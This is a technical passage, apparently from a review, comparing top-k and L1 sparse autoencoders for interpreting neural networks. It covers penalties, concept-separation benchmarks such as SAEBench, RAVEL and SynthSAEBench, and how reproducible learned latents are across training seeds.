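Some of these declines result from how the tests work. The paper also reports class purity, the share of a latent's activating images that belong to its most common class. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images in each of 1,000 classes. With 8,192 latents, the average latent fires on about 195 of these images at k = 32 and 781 at k = 128. A latent that fires on 781 images can have a purity of at most 50/781, or 0.064, even if it represents a single feature such as "dog", which covers many classes.

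For the supervised transformer, average purity fell from 0.244 to 0.065. These values are close to the limits of 0.256 and 0.064 for latents that fire equally often, though the limits are looser when frequencies vary. The fall is therefore weak evidence that the latents at k = 128 are more mixed.

Explanation scores can also miss the mixing that a small k causes. In the uneven pair from the worked example, the latent along 0.82a + 0.57b fires whenever a is present, and the other latent fires only when b occurs alone. A judge given the descriptions "a" and "b without a" could predict every firing, although about a third of the first latent's squared length lies along b. With k = 2 and the pair a − 0.2b and b, the b latent fires weakly when only a is present, so a judge given the description "b" would get these cases wrong.

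In this example, the score shows the problem with a large k but not the one with a small k. This could help explain why explanation scores are highest at low L0, while results on the overlap measure and concept-detection tasks are best at an L0 of about 200. A high score at k = 32 is therefore weak evidence that 32 is large enough.

### Training over several values of k

An ordinary top-k autoencoder works best near the k used in training. Gao and colleagues changed k after training and found that reconstruction error kept falling for values slightly above the original, then rose sharply. Adding a second reconstruction loss at four times the original k, with one eighth the weight of the first, largely prevented this. The resulting autoencoder was slightly worse at the original k but worked over the full range of values.

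Balagansky and colleagues extend the idea to every value up to k. Let x̂_j be the reconstruction from the j most active latents. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \lVert x - \hat{x}_j \rVert_2^2$$

They trained one such autoencoder, with 65,536 latents and k = 128, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. It reconstructed activations at least as well as separate top-k and batch top-k autoencoders trained for k = 32, 64 and 128. Its explanation score was almost the same at k = 128 as at k = 32. The extra terms slowed training only slightly, with each step taking 10.05 milliseconds compared with 9.92 for their fastest ordinary top-k version. Using only every eighth value of j worked equally well.

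It also kept more latents in use when the researchers lowered k after training. In ordinary top-k and batch top-k autoencoders trained at k = 128, lowering k left many more latents firing on fewer than one in 100,000 tokens.

The worked example suggests that this loss helps more when k is too large than when it is too small. Averaging the errors at k = 1 and k = 2 gives 0.20 for single-feature latents. The pair a − 0.2b and b gets 0.21 if it keeps the activations that work at k = 2, so the two solutions no longer tie. But turning the a latent slightly towards b lowers the error at k = 1 in proportion to the angle and raises the error at k = 2 only in proportion to the angle squared, so some mixing still lowers the total loss.

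Balagansky and colleagues did not test for this kind of mixing. Their training produced more latents with strong activations, which they suggest may account for the better explanation scores. The scores show that a larger k does not necessarily make latents harder to explain, but they do not show that each decoder direction matches a single feature.

### Adding a penalty to top-k

The L1 penalty that *Beyond the Hard Budget* adds to top-k autoencoders lowers the activations of unselected latents, which could otherwise take any value below the cutoff. The paper also tests a second penalty, on the ratio

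$$\frac{\lVert a \rVert_1}{\lVert a \rVert_2}$$

where a is the vector of activations before selection. The ratio is 1 if a single latent is active and √n if n latents are equally active, however strong they are. It therefore encourages concentration on a few latents without the shrinkage of an ordinary L1 penalty.

Both penalties apply only to latents that top-k selects for at least one image in the batch. Without this restriction, the penalties would push unselected latents towards zero with no opposing signal from the reconstruction. In one CLIP autoencoder, removing the restriction from the L1 penalty increased the number of dead latents from 40 to 2,514 out of 8,192.

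The table gives the average similarity scores on ImageNet for ordinary top-k, followed by those with the L1 penalty on unselected latents.

| Vision model | k = 32 | k = 64 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.498 → 0.526 | 0.464 → 0.505 | 0.424 → 0.444 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.586 → 0.594 | 0.576 → 0.591 | 0.560 → 0.580 |
| Supervised transformer | 0.346 → 0.474 | 0.239 → 0.309 | 0.155 → 0.193 |

Reconstruction hardly changed. For the supervised transformer at k = 32, the share of variance explained went from 0.776 to 0.780. In almost every setting, similarity rose by much more than it varied between the three training runs. But these gains did not make up for a larger k, since every penalised autoencoder at k = 128 still scored below the ordinary one at k = 32 for the same vision model.

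The researchers chose the penalty weight that gave the highest similarity score on validation data without worsening reconstruction. This favours the penalised versions on that score. Class purity is a partly independent check because it uses labels that were not used to choose the weight. With the penalty, it rose from 0.220 to 0.278 for CLIP at k = 32, and from 0.244 to 0.384 for the supervised transformer.

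The ratio penalty usually improved the similarity scores less than the other penalty did, but it made the autoencoder less sensitive to k. When the researchers kept fewer latents than in training, the error rose less with the ratio penalty than with ordinary top-k. When they kept more, the error rose for ordinary top-k but barely changed for either penalised version.

The L1 penalty also favours single-feature latents in the worked example. At k = 1, the activations of the unselected latents add up to 0.40 per input for single-feature latents and 0.57 for the uneven mixed pair. But the mixed pair's error is lower by 0.28, so λ would have to exceed about 1.6 to reverse the order. A smaller penalty on unselected latents reduces the incentive to mix but doesn't remove it.

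When the L1 penalty covered the selected latents as well as the unselected ones, reconstruction worsened much faster as λ rose, and the best similarity score was lower. L1's main drawback may therefore be that it penalises latents that should be active. No one has yet reported the same experiment on language models, where unselected latents may behave differently.

### Can one k suit every input?

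A fixed k is too small for some inputs and too large for others. In the worked example, k = 1 is too small for the 40% of inputs with both features, and k = 2 is too large for the rest.

Batch top-k solves the problem in this example. With an L0 of 1.4, it can use one latent for inputs with one feature and two for inputs with both, so single-feature latents reconstruct everything perfectly. The pair a − 0.2b and b would need 1.7 active latents on average to do the same, so it has a higher error at an L0 of 1.4. But the researcher still has to choose L0, and if they set it to 1.2, the incentive to mix features returns.

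Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried adjusting L0 automatically during training to minimise the overlap between decoder directions. This worked very well on toy data but needed a lot of tuning on language models. The method can easily overshoot because the overlap changes only slightly just above the right L0 and responds to adjustments with a delay.

Batch top-k also applies the same cutoff to every latent. Suppose one latent has activations above 1 when its feature is present and up to 0.8 from interference, while another has activations of 0.3 to 0.6 for its feature and up to 0.1 from interference. A cutoff of 0.9 is right for the first latent but prevents the second from ever firing, while a cutoff of 0.2 is right for the second but lets the first fire on interference. Changing L0 moves the cutoff for both latents, so no L0 is right for both.

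Results from Gemma-2-2B provide some evidence of this. At an L0 of 750, most projections of the activations onto batch top-k decoder directions were closer to zero than at an L0 of 200, which suggests less mixing. But a separate group of projections was very large, which suggests more mixing in some latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that L0 was too high for some latents and too low for others.

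JumpReLU can avoid this conflict because it learns a separate threshold for each latent. In the same study, these thresholds varied more as L0 rose, which fits the researchers' explanation of why JumpReLU did better at high L0. At low L0, however, it did about as badly as batch top-k, so separate thresholds do not make up for having too few active latents.

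## Do top-k latents separate known concepts better than L1 latents?

Top-k autoencoders do better than L1 autoencoders in most tests that edit or remove the latents for a known concept, but some of these tests are unreliable. In tests that only detect a concept, the result depends on L0 and on how researchers read the latents. L1 autoencoders do better in two settings: detecting concepts at an L0 above 200, and matching planted features whose strength varies widely.

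These tests start from concepts that researchers can label, such as the language of a text or a person's profession, and check how the latents represent them, so they don't require a description of any latent.

### Classifying text with a single latent

If a latent stands for "French text", its value alone should separate French passages from others. Gao and colleagues tested this idea on 61 yes-or-no classification tasks. For each task, they fitted a simple classifier to every latent in turn and recorded the lowest loss that any latent achieved:

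$$\min_{i,\,w,\,b}\; -\mathbb{E}\left[\,y \log \sigma(w z_i + b) + (1-y)\log\left(1 - \sigma(w z_i + b)\right)\right]$$

Here y is 1 if the text has the property and 0 if not, z_i is the value of latent i, and σ turns any number into a probability. The weight w and the offset b are fitted separately for each latent. Top-k autoencoders generally did better than L1 ones, and both did much better than single entries of the activation vector. Results improved as k rose, then worsened as it rose further.

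Gao and colleagues took z_i before the activation function, so their test skips the step in which top-k keeps some latents and drops the rest. The result therefore suggests that top-k training learns better encoder directions. The test does not measure whether the selection step makes a latent fire more cleanly.

Karvonen and colleagues used a similar test in SAEBench but found that L1 autoencoders with about 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200 did best. The two tests differ in several ways.

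| | Gao and colleagues | SAEBench |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B |
| Tasks | 61 | 35, from five datasets |
| Value of the latent | Before the activation function | After it, averaged over the tokens of a passage |
| Choice of latent | Lowest loss of all latents | Largest difference in average activation |
| Measure | Cross-entropy loss | Accuracy on held-out passages |
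| Better design | Top-k, generally | L1, at an L0 above 200 |

The choice of latent can change the result. Suppose half of the passages are French, and two latents fire only on French passages. The first has an average activation of 10 on 60% of the French passages and doesn't fire on the rest. The second has an average activation of 2 on every French passage. SAEBench's rule selects the first latent, because its average activation differs by 6 between French and other passages, compared with 2 for the second. The resulting classifier is right on 80% of passages. The method of Gao and colleagues would select the second latent, which classifies every passage correctly.

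Averaging over a passage also hides gaps in a latent's firing. A latent that fires on only a third of the tokens in a French passage can still correctly classify the passage as French.

L1's lead in SAEBench is most likely due to the high L0. When k is too large, an L1 penalty still favours single-feature latents but the top-k loss does not, as in the earlier two-feature example. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that k becomes too large on this Gemma layer somewhere above 200, so L1 should gain an advantage roughly where SAEBench shows one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and most researchers don't use an L0 above 200.

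Noise is another possible reason. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran SAEBench's tests five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the random seed. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, a difference between two autoencoders with one run each is reliable at the 95% level only if it exceeds about

$$t_{0.025,\,4} \cdot s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

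For single-latent probing, s was 0.009, so the difference has to exceed 0.035. That threshold is large compared with the range of scores. The autoencoder in this experiment scored 0.72 on average, and Karvonen and colleagues give a baseline of 0.65 for probing entries of the activation vector directly. They also say that probing scores barely differ between designs, widths or levels of sparsity. L1 leads across several autoencoders, which is more credible than a lead in a single comparison but still needs confirmation.

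A newer version of the test would suit this better. It uses 113 datasets and chooses the classifier's settings by cross-validation, and differences above 0.004 are reliable. Chanin found it the most dependable of SAEBench's quality measures, apart from reconstruction.

Probing has the advantage of distinguishing trained networks from random ones more clearly than explanation scores, which can be nearly as high for both. Karvonen and colleagues trained top-k autoencoders on Pythia-1B and on a randomly initialised copy, and probing accuracy was much higher for the trained network. On the random network, the latents did about as well as direct readings of the activation vector, or worse.

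### What a probe can't see

A probe can distinguish a single-feature latent from a mixed or composed one, but it can't distinguish a mixed latent from a composed one. In the earlier example of colours and shapes, suppose red squares, red balls, blue squares and blue balls are equally common. A probe for red on the "red" latent identifies every red object. On the mixed latent or the "red and square" latent, it reaches at most 75% accuracy because neither latent separates red balls from blue squares. The mixed latent activates equally on both, and the composed latent activates on neither.

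With values taken before the activation function, the two are exactly equivalent.

| Input | Mixed latent, before ReLU | "Red and square" latent, before ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Red ball | 0.71 | 0 |
| Blue square | 0.71 | 0 |
| Blue ball | 0 | −1.41 |

Halving the values in the last column and adding 0.71 gives the values in the middle column. The classifier in Gao and colleagues' test can choose any weight and offset, so its lowest possible loss is the same with either latent.

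Which latent scores best also depends on the labels. If the task is to find red squares, the composed latent gets a perfect score and the "red" latent reaches only 75%. Many real labels could also be combinations of features. "Dentist", for example, might be one feature of the language model or a combination of medicine, teeth and employment, and a high probing score doesn't show which.

Probing also doesn't test the decoder. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma autoencoder, so that each latent fired on the same text as before but added a different latent's direction to the reconstruction. He also built an autoencoder with random weights and the same L0. The table gives the scores from a reduced version of each test.

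| Test | Original | Decoder shuffled | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing with five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Explanation score | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling did not change probing or explanation scores, but it ruined results on the other three tests. Those tests change latents and measure the effect, so they depend on what each latent adds to the activation as well as when it fires.

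### Moving Paris to Japan

RAVEL tests whether researchers can change one fact in a language model without changing related facts. For example, they might try to make the model output that Paris is in Japan but still output that people there speak French.

Karvonen and colleagues encode the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the autoencoder and copy some of Tokyo's latent activations into Paris's, using a learned mask to select which latents to copy. They decode the result, put it back into the language model and have the model complete sentences about Paris. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. The test covers the country, continent and language of cities, and the birth country, field and gender of Nobel Prize winners.

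Karvonen and colleagues found that L1 autoencoders scored lower than all six other designs, including top-k and batch top-k, but they do not report a consistent order between those two. Matryoshka autoencoders did best overall in the usual range of L0. Scores rose with L0 and were often highest when L0 was above 400.

This is probably the strongest intervention result, because RAVEL is much less noisy than the other two tests. In Chanin's repeated runs, differences above 0.004 were reliable.

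But RAVEL scores also depend on how well the autoencoder reconstructs its input. In the other two tests, Karvonen and colleagues add the autoencoder's reconstruction error back after changing the latents, so that only the intended change reaches the classifier. They leave it out of RAVEL because adding it lowered the scores, often by about 0.02. An autoencoder that reconstructs "Paris" badly may therefore lose the information that people there speak French, even if its latents for country and language are perfectly separate. L1 autoencoders have the worst reconstruction, which could explain part of their deficit. Comparing L1 and top-k autoencoders at the same reconstruction error would help to show how much.

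RAVEL also doesn't test latents one at a time. The mask can copy any number of them, so a dictionary with ten latents for "in France" can do as well as one with a single latent. A latent that combines "in France" with "French-speaking" would lower the score whether it was composed or mixed.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Spurious correlation removal tests whether researchers can delete one concept without damaging another. Karvonen and colleagues train a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. The classifier can use profession, gender or both. They then set the latents most closely associated with gender to zero and test the classifier on biographies in which both professions include men and women. If A stands for accuracy, the score is

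$$\frac{A_{\text{after removal}} - A_{\text{before removal}}}{A_{\text{unbiased classifier}} - A_{\text{before removal}}}$$

Suppose the biased classifier is right 65% of the time before the removal and 80% after it, and a classifier trained on balanced data is right 95% of the time. The score is then (0.80 − 0.65)/(0.95 − 0.65), or 0.5.

Targeted probe perturbation extends the idea to several classes. Researchers train a classifier for each of several professions, then remove the latents most important for one of them, such as "dentist". If the dentist classifier loses 25 percentage points of accuracy and the others lose 2 on average, the score is 0.23.

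In the colour example, removing the "red" latent from a red square leaves the square. Removing either the mixed or the composed latent leaves nothing, because both have a decoder direction halfway between red and square. The two tests can therefore detect latents that combine concepts, but they can't distinguish mixed latents from composed ones.

The table gives SAEBench's results for these tests on Gemma-2-2B. In its main comparison, SAEBench removes 20 latents at a time.

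| Test | L1 compared with top-k and batch top-k | Best L0 |
|---|---|---|
| Single-latent probing | Best above an L0 of 200, with about 65,000 latents | Often moderate |
| RAVEL | Worse | High, often above 400 |
| Spurious correlation removal | Worse | Often moderate |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Worse | High, often above 400 |

The disadvantage of L1 autoencoders in spurious correlation removal may also depend on dictionary width. Most designs got worse on this test when the dictionary grew from about 16,000 to 65,000 latents, but L1 and Matryoshka autoencoders improved. L1 autoencoders still had the lowest scores. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that in most designs a wider dictionary splits each concept among more latents, so removing a fixed number of latents leaves more of the concept behind.

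L1 autoencoders did about as well as the others on SAEBench's one other intervention test. Researchers pick latents that fire often on texts about hazardous biology and rarely on Wikipedia, and set them to negative values whenever they fire. The score is higher if the language model then gets more biology questions wrong but still correctly answers questions on subjects such as history. The test would not detect a latent that mixes biology with a subject outside these questions. Gemma-2-2B also knew enough to be tested on only one of the available question sets, so this result is weak evidence either way.

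### Does strong sparsity pack concepts together?

Karvonen and colleagues did not expect RAVEL and targeted probe perturbation to favour such a high L0. They suggest that strong sparsity forces an autoencoder to pack several concepts into each active latent, which makes the concepts harder to separate.

The mixing that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found at low L0 supports this, but the evidence from SAEBench is weaker. RAVEL scores could rise with L0 simply because reconstruction improves. Targeted probe perturbation doesn't have this problem, but it is very noisy. Scores on spurious correlation removal, which also tests how well latents separate concepts, are no better at a high L0.

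The hypothesis also can't explain why L1 does worse than top-k at the same L0, since both methods then have the same number of active latents. The difference could come from L1's stronger incentive to merge features that occur together, which also causes absorption.

### Are the removal tests reliable?

Chanin, who worked on SAEBench, advises researchers to stop using spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. When he removed 20 latents from a Gemma autoencoder in repeated runs, targeted probe perturbation scores averaged 0.045, with a standard deviation of 0.016. By his formula, two autoencoders run once each would have to differ by 0.063, more than the average score, to be told apart. For spurious correlation removal, the average score was 0.263 and the required difference was 0.031.

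Both scores can also fall during training. Chanin saved 28 checkpoints for each of four autoencoders, two batch top-k and two Matryoshka. With 500 latents removed, both scores declined in all four. With ten removed, the spurious correlation removal score still declined in the two batch top-k autoencoders, although reconstruction kept improving. Chanin considers this a clear failure because it implies that less training gives better latents.

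That conclusion is somewhat premature for spurious correlation removal. Absorption also increases as training continues, so concepts may really become harder to remove with a few latents. If so, later checkpoints should score lower. We need autoencoders whose true quality is known to tell whether a falling score is an error.

### Planted features

Researchers choose the features in synthetic data, so the true features are known. *SynthSAEBench* uses 16,384 features in a 768-dimensional space. Some are more frequent than others, some tend to occur together, and about two thirds belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature can occur only when its general feature does. The autoencoders have 4,096 latents, so they can't represent every feature separately.

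The benchmark includes L1 and batch top-k autoencoders, among others, trained at seven levels of L0 from 15 to 45, with five runs at each level. A controller adjusts the L1 penalty during training until L0 reaches its target, so sparsity is closely matched. Dead latents, which had distorted earlier comparisons, were not a problem for the L1 autoencoders.

To measure how well the decoder matches the planted features, the benchmark pairs each latent with a different feature so that the total similarity is as high as possible. It then averages over the pairs:

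$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{(i,j)} \lvert w_j \cdot d_i \rvert$$

L is the number of latents, w_j is the decoder direction of latent j, d_i is the direction of its paired feature, and all directions have length one. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 if every latent points exactly along its feature.

The benchmark also measures whether each latent fires when its closest feature is present. Together, these measures can tell all three kinds of latent apart. The table shows this for "red", again with the four kinds of object equally common.

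| Latent | Similarity with red | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red and square | 0.71 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Mixed | 0.71 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 |

The composed latent has low recall because it doesn't fire on red balls, and the mixed latent has low precision because it fires on blue squares. A "red" latent that no longer fires on red squares because of absorption would have the same precision and recall as the composed latent, but its decoder similarity would still be 1.

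*SynthSAEBench* averages these measures over all latents, so it doesn't show how many are of each kind. As L0 rises, average recall improves and average precision falls, as in the spelling task. This is consistent with latents being composed or absorbed at low L0 and mixed at high L0.

No design came close to recovering all the features. Matryoshka autoencoders had the best latents, with a peak F1 of about 0.88, while classifiers trained directly on the activations averaged 0.97. Batch top-k and JumpReLU performed almost identically at L0s of 20 and 25. Chanin's later set of 35 autoencoders, trained on the same data, included L1 and batch top-k designs. Their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so the average latent in each was well short of matching a single feature's direction.

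L1 autoencoders had the highest MCC of all designs, including Matryoshka, in one variant of the data. The planted features normally have an average strength between 4 and 5, and in this variant their strength varied much more around that average. F1 fell for every design because weak activations became hard to distinguish from interference. *SynthSAEBench* does not explain why L1 had the highest MCC.

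One possible reason is that merging features is less worthwhile when their strengths vary. Suppose two features at right angles both have strength 5. An L1 autoencoder that uses one latent halfway between them, instead of two separate ones, lowers its penalty by 2.93λ and reconstructs the input perfectly. If the strengths are 9 and 1, the merged latent lowers the penalty by the same amount but leaves a squared error of 32, so merging reduces the total loss only if λ is above about 11. Top-k autoencoders would also merge less often, but at constant strengths L1 favors merging more than top-k does, so L1 autoencoders may benefit more from variable strengths.

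If features in language models vary this much in strength, the usual preference for top-k could be wrong for researchers who care mainly about decoder directions. *SynthSAEBench* does not claim that language model features vary this much, and it assumes that every feature is a single linear direction, which may not be true in real networks.

The benchmark also shows that a more thorough form of hard selection does not always find better features. Matching pursuit autoencoders choose latents one at a time, each time taking the latent that best matches what the earlier ones left unexplained. They had the best reconstruction but poor F1 and MCC. When the planted features overlapped more, these autoencoders reconstructed better but their latents got worse, so they seem to use the overlap to lower reconstruction error without learning the features.

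### Checking the other tests against planted features

Chanin used the same data to check probing and the two removal tests. He built synthetic versions of all three and compared his 35 autoencoders' scores on them with their MCC. The table gives the rank correlations for features that the autoencoders had the capacity to represent.

| Test | Correlation with MCC |
|---|---|
| Probing with one latent | 0.70 |
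| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents removed | 0.65 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 latents removed | −0.64 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 10 latents removed | −0.03 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 500 latents removed | 0.60 |

Probing accuracy tracks the quality of the decoder directions fairly well, even though probes use only the encoder. But accuracy can saturate too early to distinguish between autoencoders. With 16 latents per probe, it was above 0.99 on single planted features for almost every autoencoder, although their MCC values differed widely. A probe can combine several mixed latents to isolate a feature that none of them represents alone.

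A perfect dictionary made from the planted features scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders, although the test looks reasonable with ten latents. The test's correlation with MCC ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 across four versions of the synthetic data. Removing more latents made the test worse, so at least some of the decline in scores during training probably reflects a fault in the test.

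Targeted probe perturbation did badly in a different way. With ten latents removed, its scores did not correlate with MCC for features that the autoencoders could represent, but had a correlation of 0.42 for features that they lacked the capacity to represent. A good score may therefore reflect how an autoencoder blends missing features into its latents.

These results weaken SAEBench's evidence against L1. L1's low score on targeted probe perturbation means little, and its low score on spurious correlation removal is only moderate evidence. RAVEL needs a real language model, so Chanin couldn't check it this way. The RAVEL and absorption results are the best evidence that top-k latents separate concepts better at matched L0.

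### Positions on a game board

Chess and Othello are a middle ground between synthetic data and ordinary language. A small language model can learn from game transcripts, and researchers know the position after every move, so they can check whether a latent represents a property such as "there is a knight on f3". A latent for "knight on f3 and bishop on c4" would have high precision but low recall for the knight, so a test that measures both can distinguish it from a latent for the knight alone.

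Researchers used this method in 2024 to test the p-anneal penalty, which improved scores on both the standard measures and the new ones based on board positions. An autoencoder can therefore recover known properties better than one trained with a plain L1 penalty, even without hard competition between latents.

The board tests seem less useful for telling other designs apart. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that they do not distinguish Matryoshka autoencoders from the other autoencoders, although Matryoshka has a clear lead on absorption. Perhaps its advantage is limited to general and specific concepts like those in the spelling task. The tests may also be too coarse to show a difference, and a list of pieces and squares may not match the network's own features any better than labels such as "dentist" do.

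### Breaking latents into smaller parts

Planted features and board positions give researchers a list of elementary properties to compare with the latents. Without such a list, researchers can look for smaller parts by training a meta-autoencoder, which takes the decoder directions of an existing autoencoder as its data and rebuilds each one as a sum of a few more basic directions. Karvonen and colleagues cite work by Bussmann, Pearce and others (2024) in which single decoder directions broke up into several subfeatures, and interpret this as a sign that sparsity can lead an autoencoder to combine independent concepts.

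Such a result shows that latents share components, but it can't show why. Three different latents could break up in the same way:

| Latent | Decoder direction | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Composed | 0.71 red + 0.71 square | Only red squares |
| Mixed | 0.71 red + 0.71 square | Anything red or square |
| Single-feature | 0.60 fruit + 0.80 apple-specific part | Apples |

The composed and mixed latents have the same decoder direction, so a meta-autoencoder must treat them identically. Even if the "apple" latent exactly matches the network's own direction for apples, the meta-autoencoder still splits it, because the directions for apples and bananas share a part for fruit. Overlap between the directions of related features is therefore enough to produce subfeatures, even if the original autoencoder learned the features correctly.

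To distinguish these cases, researchers could also check when the latent fires, which separates composed latents from mixed ones. A second check would be to remove one part of the latent's direction from the language model's activations. If removing the red part of a "red and square" latent changes the model's predictions about colour but not shape, the model probably uses the two parts separately. If removing the fruit part of "apple" worsens all of the model's predictions about apples, "apple" may be a single feature.

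The meta-autoencoder's own sparsity can also distort the result. If it can use only two parts for each direction, training again favors combining parts that often occur together, so its parts may not be elementary either.

The method could still help compare L1 and top-k. If L1 training favors merging features more than top-k training does, the method should break up L1 decoder directions more often than those of a top-k autoencoder with the same width and L0. Overlap between related features in the network would affect both dictionaries, so a large difference would more likely come from how they were trained.

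## Does a second training run, or a second model, yield the same latents?

Repeating the training is another way to test a dictionary without a list of known features. Two autoencoders trained on the same activations often learn different latents, and at matched sparsity this seems to happen more with top-k than with L1. This does not show which method gives more single-feature latents, because two runs can learn the same wrong latent or different correct ones. Batch top-k does better than L1 when one autoencoder is trained on two language models at once, because an L1 penalty often makes a concept that both models represent look specific to one of them.

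### Why two runs might disagree

Training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. If the latents were the network's own features, and the dictionary had room for all of them, changing the seed should change only their order. If several dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well, the seed can determine which one the autoencoder learns.

In the earlier example with two features and k = 2, the tilted pair a − 0.2b and b reconstructed the inputs as well as the single-feature latents did. Now suppose a also occurs with a third feature c, which has its own latent. Reconstructing a + c takes two active latents with the single-feature set but three with the tilted pair, because the b latent has to fire as well to cancel the −0.2b. Only the single-feature set can therefore reconstruct this input perfectly at k = 2, while both can at k = 3.

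Top-k training runs should agree less on their latents when k is larger than the number of features present. An L1 penalty favours single-feature latents over alternatives that reconstruct the input equally well, so L1 runs should agree more.

### Matching the latents

Latents have no fixed order, so researchers first have to find each latent's counterpart in the other run. The simplest method picks the latent with the highest cosine similarity, but several latents can then have the same counterpart. The Hungarian algorithm instead pairs the latents one to one to maximize their total similarity. The table gives the similarities between two latents from one run and two from the other.

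| | P (run 2) | Q (run 2) |
|---|---|---|
| A (run 1) | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| B (run 1) | 0.90 | 0.20 |

P is the nearest neighbour of both A and B, so nearest-neighbour matching gives an average of 0.93. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A with Q and B with P, for an average of 0.75. Paulo and Belrose (2025) report in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that the two methods usually pick the same counterpart in real autoencoders.

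The result depends more on how researchers summarise the matches. An average similarity of 0.80 could mean that every latent has a similarity of 0.80, in which case all of them exceed a threshold of 0.7, or that 60% have a similarity of 1 and the rest 0.5, in which case only 60% do. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both the average and the share above a threshold. It also reports a stricter measure from Paulo and Belrose, which counts a latent as shared only if its encoder and decoder directions each match the same counterpart with a similarity of at least 0.7.

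### Top-k runs that share fewer than half their latents

Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changed only the seed. By the strict definition, the two autoencoders shared 42% of their latents. With seven more seeds, about 35% of a run's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight runs. Two autoencoders with about 131,000 latents each, trained on the much larger Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%.

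For top-k autoencoders trained on Pythia, the overlap in latents between runs fell as width or k increased and rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose infer that absorption is not the main cause of the disagreement, because raising k reduces both absorption and overlap, while longer training increases both.

Many of the unshared latents were easy to explain. A language model described each latent, then used the description to predict which of 200 passages activated it. Half of them did, so guessing would score 0.5. The average score was 0.72. Latents that appeared in more runs scored higher on average, but a considerable share of those found in only one run also scored well. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and scored 0.87. Its counterpart, with a similarity of only 0.10, responded to groups of characters inside longer words.

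Paulo and Belrose found that L1 and Gated autoencoders trained on GPT-2 had more overlap between seeds than top-k ones, even after controlling for sparsity. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found the same with a different measure. Only 0.3% of the latents were unstable in an L1 autoencoder with about 62 active latents, but it explained much less of the variance than a top-k autoencoder at comparable sparsity.

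The same paper reports that hierarchical top-k, which trains at several values of k at once, was more stable than ordinary top-k. This fits the worked example, where training at k = 1 as well as k = 2 removes the tie. JumpReLU also improved stability, and at higher sparsity it explained about as much variance as top-k, so greater stability doesn't always require worse reconstruction.

Stability also depends strongly on k. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that about 64% of latents were stable at k = 64 and 56% at k = 128, but almost none at k = 256. More training data increased stability at the two smaller values of k, but hardly at all at k = 256.

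### A study with the opposite ranking

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that high agreement between runs is achievable and that top-k achieves it best. They measure agreement by the average similarity of matched decoder directions, as *SynthSAEBench* does, but they compare the latents with those from a second run instead of with planted features. The table gives their results for five designs.

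| Design | Pythia-160M, 16,384 latents | Gemma-2-2B, 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Batch top-k | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| L1 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

The different measures explain part of the contrast with Paulo and Belrose, since an average of 0.82 is compatible with a much lower share of matched latents. They can't fully explain it, because in one pair of top-k runs from Song and colleagues, 83% of the matches had a similarity above 0.58. Song and colleagues also used narrower autoencoders, and they tried several values of k and reported the one with the highest agreement (20 on Pythia and 80 on Gemma).

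Dead latents probably explain why L1 came last. Song and colleagues include them in the average, and their L1 autoencoder on Pythia had more of them than the top-k one, with many matches at a similarity close to zero. If half of the latents were dead and matched at zero, the average would be 0.47 even if the live ones agreed at 0.94. Gated autoencoders, which also train with an L1 penalty, support this explanation because they had few dead latents and agreed almost as well as top-k.

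Song and colleagues did not match sparsity either. For each design, they chose the setting with the highest agreement, whatever its L0. The best L1 setting on Pythia was the strongest penalty they tried, so a stronger one might have done better. Their results show that a well-tuned top-k autoencoder can learn fairly repeatable latents, but not how the two designs compare at equal sparsity. The comparisons at similar sparsity suggest that L1 latents are more repeatable.

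*Aligned Training* (2026) changed the training procedure but not the architecture, and improved agreement between seeds for both L1-style ReLU and top-k autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B. Some of the disagreement between seeds in older studies may therefore come from how researchers trained the autoencoders.

### Does the mathematics guarantee agreement?

Song and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for top-k. Suppose that different codes with at most k active latents always produce different reconstructions. If two dictionaries have this property and both perfectly reconstruct a sufficiently varied set of inputs, they must contain the same directions, apart from order and scale. For a dictionary with M latents, the theorem uses a set of

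$$k \binom{M}{k}^2$$

inputs. With 16,384 latents and k = 20, that is about 10¹³³, and trained autoencoders never reach zero error anyway. The theorem shows that sparsity can in principle pin down a dictionary, but it does not guarantee agreement on language models.

Agreement can occur with far less data than the formula gives. In a synthetic test with 16 features in eight dimensions and k = 3, the formula gives 940,800 inputs, but Song and colleagues used 50,000. The top-k latents still had an average similarity of 0.97 with the true features, compared with 0.63 for the L1 latents. They set k to the true number of active features, which nobody knows for a language model.

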